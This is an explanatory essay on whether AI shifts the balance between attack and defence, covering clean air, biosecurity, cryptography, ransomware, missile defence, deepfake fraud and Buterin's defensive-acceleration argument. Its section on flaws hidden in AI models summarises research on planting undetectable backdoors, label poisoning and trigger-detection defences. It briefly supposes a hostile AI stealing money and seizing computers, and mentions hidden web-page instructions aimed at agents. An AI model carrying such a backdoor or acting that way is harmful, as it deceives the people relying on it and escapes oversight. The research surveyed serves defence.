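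Engineers compare methods of cleaning air by equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes or disables as much of a pathogen as supplying a roomful of clean air would. If the air is well mixed, going from 2 changes an hour to 12 cuts the amount of virus people breathe to about a sixth. If an attacker then made the pathogen six times as infectious, the defender would need 72 changes an hour to bring the risk back down to its level at 12. So within a single room, neither side gains an advantage when air changes and infectiousness increase in proportion.

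The advantage appears when many buildings have clean air, because small changes in transmission compound. If each case would otherwise lead to three more, and clean air prevents a third of transmissions, each case leads to only two more. The 20th round of infection then has about a million new cases instead of 3.5 billion. Preventing more than two-thirds of transmissions would make the outbreak die out.

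An attacker could cancel the improvement from three to two by making the pathogen 50 percent more contagious. But installing more air cleaners is much more predictable than modifying a pathogen that way.

The table gives figures collected by Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*. The figure for homemade cleaners assumes a room of 15 by 15 by 8 feet. The tests used different pathogens and rooms, so the figures are only a rough guide.

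| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade cleaner with a fan and five filters | 20 to 28 | Under $100, plus $80 to $90 a year | Noise and size |
| Ultraviolet light in the upper part of a room | 24 in hospital rooms | $900 to $1,600 per fixture | Needs a high ceiling |
| Far-ultraviolet light throughout a room | 35 to 184 in a test chamber | $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 1,000 square feet | Long-term safety uncertain |
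| Triethylene glycol, a disinfecting vapor | 9 to 29 | Under $300 for a dispenser that covers 600 square feet | Few safety tests on people |

Far-ultraviolet light disables viruses but barely penetrates skin and eyes, so people can stay in the room. The only long-term human study tracked six eye doctors for a year and found no harm. The lamps create ozone, which ventilation or carbon filters have to remove. *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* finds that low doses disable many respiratory viruses but that bacterial spores need much higher doses, so a filter that catches spores is a useful addition.

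Opening windows can work too. During a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, classroom ventilation was increased to 14 or 15 air changes an hour, and infections among close contacts fell by 97 percent. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and the two large trials in care homes were much less encouraging.

In the first, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues switched ultraviolet devices on and off in parts of four Australian care homes for about two years. The parts averaged 3.81 infections each per six-week period with the devices on and 4.17 with them off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An analysis added later found 12.2 percent fewer infections with the devices on. If that estimate is right, the devices would prevent more than 90 cases per 1,000 residents each year, as Shoubridge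 and Rogers (2026) calculate in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*.

The devices covered dining rooms and corridors but not bedrooms. If people catch only 30 percent of their infections in the treated areas, perfectly clean air there can prevent at most 30 percent. The trial was designed to detect a 50 percent reduction.

The second trial compared 48 British care homes given HEPA cleaners with 47 that had none. It found no benefit, but CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that homes counted as compliant if they ran the cleaners just 20 percent of the time. Staff mostly used the lowest setting to reduce noise. Two outside experts calculated that the cleaners provided only one or two air changes an hour, while US health authorities recommend five.

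The British trial provides little evidence about how well powerful cleaners work when they run all day, but it shows how hard it can be to get people to use them. Equipment built into ceilings or ducts avoids some of this problem. AI might find cheaper lamps or quieter fans, but owners still have to pay to install and maintain the equipment in millions of buildings.

### Respirators and broad sequencing

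A respirator filters the air one person breathes. An N95 costs about a dollar and must capture at least 95 percent of test particles. US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure tenfold. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, and each respirator cuts the virus tenfold, the healthy person breathes in about a hundredth as much virus as if neither wore one.

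People have to keep respirators on to get this protection. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear either N95s or medical masks when caring for patients with COVID-19. In their 2022 report, 9.3 percent of the N95 group and 10.5 percent of the mask group caught the disease, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the infected workers probably caught it at home or elsewhere. A government could stockpile respirators before an attack without knowing which pathogen to expect, but people would still have to wear them correctly for months.

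Broad sequencing can help people learn when to put on protective equipment. A laboratory reads a large share of all the genetic material in a sample, rather than testing it for particular diseases. Chinese scientists identified the COVID-19 virus this way in January 2020, using fluid from one patient's lungs. Laboratories can also monitor sewage for any sequence that becomes steadily more common. Steady growth is suspicious in itself, so this method doesn't require predicting what the sequence does, which is the hardest part of screening DNA orders.

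An early outbreak, however, leaves very little genetic material in sewage. To detect it at half the size, a laboratory has to sequence about twice as much material. Because infections grow exponentially, the extra sequencing gains little time. If infections double every five days, ten times as much sequencing brings the warning only about 17 days earlier. But the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022.

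Those 17 days would still be valuable if officials acted on the warning, because they would be responding to an outbreak a tenth the size.

### AI-designed vaccines and antibodies

AI has made it much faster to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. It found at least one that attached for half of the targets, and the process took less than two weeks. Older methods often search through millions of candidates. But an antibody that attaches to a virus may still fail to stop it, or may be unsafe.

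Fast design is especially useful when a virus keeps changing. By the end of January 2023, no antibody drug against the COVID-19 virus still had US authorization, because new variants resisted them all. AI can propose replacements quickly, and regulators don't always require a full new trial. In 2024 they authorized a new antibody partly by comparing its effect on the virus with an earlier antibody's.

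Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A dose of one widely used COVID-19 antibody treatment contained 1,200 milligrams of antibodies, so a billion doses would have required 1,200 metric tons. A dose of Moderna's original vaccine contained a tenth of a milligram of genetic material. Antibodies are therefore better suited to protecting health workers and people at high risk than to protecting whole populations.

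Vaccines need less material, but far more people have to agree to take them. Scientists at the University of Washington used computers to design the particles in SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine, with methods older than today's AI. After a trial with about 4,000 adults, South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, 19 months after Britain authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine. Most South Koreans had already received other vaccines by then, and the manufacturer stopped production within months because of low demand.

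## What separates the favorable cases from the others

Encryption, machine-checked proofs and memory-safe languages give defenders a large advantage, while vaccines and ordinary bug fixes don't. Five conditions seem to explain most of the difference.

### Five conditions

- The defender chooses the problem that the attacker must solve. The designers of AES could scramble messages however they liked, and picked a method that nobody knows how to undo without the key. Nobody chose the molecules that viruses use to enter human cells.
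- People know the rules of the system exactly. A proof can cover every input only if engineers know what each instruction does.
- Checking a defense is cheap. A compiler can check a Rust program in minutes, while a vaccine trial takes months. Cheap checks also let defenders accept work from an AI they don't trust.
- Defenders can replace a broken part quickly. A flaw that lasts a day does much less damage than one that lasts ten years.
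- The defender can draw a fresh secret at random. Someone who has studied AES for a decade still knows nothing about a key that a phone generated a second ago.

The scores in the table are rough judgments.

| Defense | Defender chooses the problem | People know the rules exactly | Checks are cheap | Replacement is quick | Fresh random secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes: designers choose the cipher and key length | Mostly: the method is exact, but nobody has proved it hard to break | Partly: testing software against the standard is easy, but ruling out a better attack isn't | Partly: a new key takes seconds, a new algorithm years | Yes: users draw their own keys |
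| Verified code | Yes: engineers write the program and its specification | Mostly: programming languages can be exact, but hardware models have gaps | Yes: a computer checks the proof | Mostly: AI can often repair a proof within an hour, but users still have to update | No, and it needs none |
| Memory safety | Yes: language designers rule out the errors | Mostly: unsafe code and processors are exceptions | Yes: the compiler takes minutes | Partly: a flawed compiler is easy to fix, but old C code is slow to replace | No, and it needs none |
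| Sandboxes | Partly: engineers choose the boundary, but programs need openings in it | Partly: engineers can list the permitted requests, but the kernel behind them is complicated | Partly: proof is practical only for small boundaries | Mostly: browsers update within days, but nobody can update a chip's design | Partly: memory addresses are random, but attackers can often learn them |
| Ordinary software | Partly: developers can redesign it, but old code limits them | Partly: computers follow exact rules, but nobody has written down all that the program should do | No: tests miss most inputs | Partly: some users update within days and others never do | No: passwords and keys don't remove flaws |
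| Biology | No: people can't redesign their bodies | No: nobody has an exact model of the body | No: trials take months | No: a new vaccine takes most of a year | Barely: immune receptors are random, but an attacker doesn't have to guess them |

A defender doesn't need all five conditions, since verified code and memory-safe languages work well even though encryption is the only one of the six with a strong secret. Two combinations seem to be enough. A hard problem and a random secret make attacks require too much computation, while exact rules and quick checks can rule out a whole class of attacks. Both combinations depend on controlling the design, and people don't control the design of their own bodies.

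Quick replacement limits the damage when another defense fails, though it doesn't create an advantage by itself. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because its other software depends on something older than the iPhone. Attackers who use AI don't have to wait for a committee to approve each change. Encryption is also slow to replace when an algorithm fails. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that eight large technology companies have joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, but that move will still take years.

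Clean air meets more of the conditions than biological defense as a whole. People decide how to ventilate their buildings, and they can measure a filter's performance in minutes and replace it the same day. But they have no secret like an encryption key, and they can't choose how contagious a pathogen is, so their advantage is much smaller than the one encryption gives defenders.

The conditions came from these six cases, so it isn't surprising that they fit. Ransomware, hidden flaws in AI models, missile defense and the deception of people are better tests.

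### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. Adam Young and Moti Yung described this use of public-key encryption in 1996. The program encrypts the files with a random symmetric key, then encrypts that key with a public key whose matching private key only the criminal holds. If the criminal has made no mistakes, recovering the files without the private key takes the same 2^128 steps as reading a stranger's encrypted messages.

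The criminal has chosen the problem, knows its rules exactly and has generated a fresh secret. As expected under these conditions, whoever sets the problem has an enormous advantage, but here that is the attacker.

Ransomware victims do best when they don't need the key. A company with a recent backup that the criminals couldn't reach can restore its files without it, though backups are less useful when the criminals also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Patching prevents many infections. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

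Ransomware can also have bugs, even when its encryption relies on a hard mathematical problem. On some computers running Windows XP, WannaCry left the prime numbers used to make its RSA key in memory, and the researcher Adrien Guinet published a tool that could recover them if the owner hadn't restarted the machine.

### Flaws hidden in AI models

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request, so the model always approves their loans. The bank would test the model on ordinary applications and find it accurate.

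Their strongest theorem concerns random Fourier features, a particular way of training simple models. Assume that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Then a dishonest trainer can produce a model and a secret key with two properties:

- Anyone with the key can take any input and change the model's answer by altering the input slightly.
- No polynomial-time test can tell the model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even if the tester has all of the model's weights and training data.

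They prove a similar result for a simple kind of neural network under a different assumption. They also prove a weaker theorem for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest maker can add a backdoor to the classifier, and someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered model's answer differs from the original's.

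As with ransomware, the attacker sets the hard problem and holds the secret. A better mathematician could therefore help the defender. A polynomial-time attack on general lattices would be a disaster for post-quantum encryption, but it would also remove the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor. The quantum attack of November 2026 applies only to structured lattices, so the proof's assumption that general lattice problems are hard still stands.

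Defenders do better when they take over some of the attacker's choices. In the lattice-based construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A bank could prevent this by supplying those numbers and demanding proof that the trainer used them correctly. But producing the proof takes much more work than the training, and the approach doesn't help a bank that also relies on the trainer to choose the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider adding random noise to each input, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

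A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y safely, the defender picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results, which cancels out u. At least one of the three calculations is wrong at most 45 percent of the time, so the defender can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

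The defender uses random numbers to move each question away from the one the attacker corrupted. This works only if the task has enough mathematical structure to relate the answers to different questions. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows how to do the same for a general-purpose language model.

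Another approach is to watch for the trigger while the model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. The attacker must make the model wrong on a randomly chosen input while changing its answers on only a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender then sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

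The defender can learn from other examples how the model usually behaves, predict its answer to the suspicious input, and compare that prediction with the real answer. Repeating this with different examples and taking a vote makes the check more reliable. With unlimited computation, the defense works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d measures how varied the possible models are. With realistic computation, it works for any kind of function that can be learned efficiently. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense works for all programs of moderate size.

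The attacker's advantage also disappears if the attacker controls too little of the training process. In poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by adding bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on those examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the model can learn the rule from training, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training.

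Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a rule based on a hard lattice-like problem, both stayed at chance. In practice, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker can make rare. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can edit the model's weights directly, such as the model's maker.

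### Does extra computation help the attacker or the defender?

Attackers can also fool an honestly trained model, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask what happens when one side has far more computation than the other. For tasks in which the model sorts inputs into categories, they prove that one of two things must be true. Leaving out constants, these are:

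- an attacker with S steps can fool every defender with far fewer than √S steps, using inputs that those defenders can't tell from normal ones; or
- a defender with S steps can build a model that gets most answers right, or at least detects the attack, against every attacker with far fewer than √S steps.

If S is a trillion, √S is a million. The task determines which side can use such a lead, so a defender gains from being able to choose a favorable task.

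Their other main result concerns tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial, but the result suggests an advantage that the five conditions leave out. A defender who can respond after seeing the attack may need less margin than one who must commit in advance, as someone encrypting a message does.

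### Missile defense

A long-range missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where there is almost no air resistance. A light balloon and a heavy warhead released together therefore follow nearly the same path. Unless the defender can tell them apart with its sensors, it has to shoot at both.

Suppose an attacker launches ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys. A defender who fires two interceptors at each of the 100 objects needs 200 interceptors. In 2024 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles aimed at its territory. Each interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, while a decoy can be very cheap.

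The conditions predict this outcome well. The attacker chooses both what to launch and the secret, which is the location of the warhead. The laws of motion are exact, but the defender doesn't know what the missile carries. Realistic tests are expensive, and replacing an interceptor design takes years. But the attacker's advantage grows only linearly, since each extra decoy adds one more object to hit. Better sensors or much cheaper interceptors could reduce that advantage, though an attacker could respond by making the warheads and decoys look more alike.

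Defenders have also considered hiding targets among many possible locations. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western United States. The Soviet Union wouldn't have known which shelters were occupied, so it would have had to hit all of them to be sure of destroying every missile. President Reagan canceled the plan in 1981.

This defense would have used a fresh random secret but multiplied the attacker's work by only 23, because the attacker could hit the shelters one at a time. Similarly, an attacker who can test a password letter by letter needs only a few hundred guesses. A random secret gives an exponential advantage only when the attacker has to guess all of it at once.

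### Deceiving people

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call. The other people on the call, including a senior executive, were AI-generated fakes.

Digital signatures could prevent this kind of fraud. If the company's bank accepted only payment orders signed with the executive's secret key, a convincing face and voice would not be enough, and forging the signature might take 2^128 steps. But a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the message. An executive who is lying or has been fooled can still put a valid signature on a false statement, and an attacker might need only one phone call to persuade the executive to sign.

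Most of the conditions fail when the target is a person's judgment. People can't install a new way of judging evidence, and nobody has an exact rule for deciding whether a claim is true. A claim made up in seconds can take days to check. Organizations can still choose which problem a fraudster has to solve. For example, if large payments need approval from two people, each called back on a known number, the fraudster has to deceive both or intercept the calls.

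In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) calls the protection of computers and accounts "cyber defense". Reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is in these cases. When they can't, as with misinformation, he uses the term "info defense". For info defense, he likes how Community Notes works. It lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, and displays those that people across the political spectrum have rated as helpful. This makes it harder for one faction to take over the system, but a note with broad support can still be false.

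### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people should speed up technologies that favor defense rather than those that favor attack. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

Buterin's case is partly political. People who can protect themselves easily have less need of a powerful authority to protect them. Switzerland has been able to leave much of its government to its regions partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Buterin thinks technology can have a similar effect. More secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and faster access to vaccines gives them less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

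A May 2026 essay, published in translation as *Vitalik*, describes AI's ability to find bugs as a serious but temporary problem. It predicts that defenders will end up better off than before, because programs have a limited number of flaws and many techniques have been reducing that number for decades. The essay doesn't rely on proof alone, and predicts that proof will help most where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it.

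This forecast is most convincing for software that has exact rules and can be checked with little computation, and less convincing for machines that nobody patches, however good bug-finding tools become.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) discusses the criticism he finds most compelling, which is that people may not have time to build these defenses if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, so they also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. He responds by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI. One version would make owners liable for any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

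If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips might run only if three international bodies had all signed their approval that week. A company couldn't feasibly forge the signatures, so this would use the defender's advantage in cryptography to help control AI chips, where defenders have no such advantage. The company could still tamper with the chips or secretly build others that don't need approval.

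Critics also point out that Buterin's examples of successful repairs, such as reducing smog and protecting the ozone layer, concern problems that built up slowly, so people had decades to respond. Quick repair is much less useful if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Vitalik Buterin also objects to leaving defense to a single company. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* describes a new essay in which he opposes a plan for one supposedly safe laboratory to gain a decisive lead.

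### Does an attacker need to win in only one domain?

A more pessimistic forecast is based on attackers' ability to choose where to attack. A hostile AI or a terrorist group might use a pathogen, a cyberattack or mass deception, and success in any one of these could be enough. On this view, strong defenses in one domain don't make up for weak defenses in another.

An attacker needs to win in only one domain, so each additional domain the attacker tries lowers the defender's chance of holding them all. If the attacker tries five domains and the defender has an independent 90 percent chance of holding each one, the chance of holding all five is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Additional layers within a sandbox help the defender, because an attacker has to get through every layer.

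The argument implies that defenders gain most from spending on their weakest domain. If they have a 99 percent chance of holding each of four domains but only a 50 percent chance in biology, their chance of holding all five is 48 percent. Making the four strong domains perfect raises this to just 50 percent, while improving biology from 50 to 75 percent raises it to 72, so strengthening encryption further would do little for a world that is most vulnerable to pandemics.

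Some people who make this argument add that attackers can break laws that defenders have to obey. For example, a hostile AI can steal money and take over computers. But defenders can use courts, police, public money and the cooperation of the companies whose equipment an attacker needs.

For this argument, an attacker's success in a domain has to mean causing irreversible damage, because most successful cyberattacks don't come close to threatening a whole society. Domains also overlap. Someone planning a biological attack may have to buy equipment, order DNA and communicate with others, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice. Overlap helps defenders if one detection stops the whole plan, but it helps the attacker if breaking into one system gives access to several domains.

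### Has the balance moved before?

Others expect AI to change the balance very little, because earlier technologies seem to have had little effect on it. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading DNA has also fallen steeply without an obvious rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend.

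One possible explanation is that most attackers also have to defend. An army has to hold the land it captures, and a hacking group has to protect its own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier may therefore also harm the people who use it.

This evidence is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but it doesn't show that the balance stayed the same. War deaths depend on alliances, politics and how many people want to fight, as well as on how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Cannons made many castles obsolete, and machine guns later gave defenders an advantage that tanks helped to overcome. A long-term average can hide shifts like these. The explanation also doesn't fit lone attackers well, because someone who releases a pathogen and doesn't expect to survive has nothing to defend.

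Cryptography shows that a large and lasting shift toward defense can happen when designers gain control of the problem and learn to remove shortcuts that let attackers avoid trying every key. The Enigma machine that the German army used in the Second World War had about 1.6 × 10^20 settings, equivalent to a 67-bit key, which was too many for anyone to search at the time. Polish and British codebreakers still read its messages, partly because the machine never encrypted a letter as itself. AES has been a public standard since 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

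### Is there one balance?

Critics object that each pair of attacker and target has its own balance, so no single number can rise, fall or stand still, as all three forecasts can seem to suggest. A criminal who will steal from any of 10,000 companies can pick the weakest, so better security at the other 9,999 makes little difference. A spy who wants one company's designs has to defeat that company, and better security elsewhere doesn't stop the spy.

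Either of two rivals could attack, so there are also two balances between attack and defense to consider. Even if attacking would take each side a lot of resources, both may want to strike first if defending would take even more. Improving a defense can then make war more likely. For example, a country that believes its missile defenses will stop retaliation may be more willing to start a war, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defenses in 1972.

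One option is to compare only a specific attack with a specific defense, in a stated unit. For example, searching for a 128-bit key takes the same amount of computation whether the searcher is a criminal or a government, and whatever they hope to read. This comparison leaves out bribery, stolen passwords and every other way to get the message, but engineers can still use it to choose a key length.

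Supporters of d/acc can also reply that they don't need an overall score to decide what to build. A memory-safe video decoder protects its users from both criminals and spies without making it easier to attack anyone else. If only one country cleaned its air, its government might be less afraid to use a contagious weapon, which is a reason to make air-cleaning equipment cheap enough for other countries to use too.
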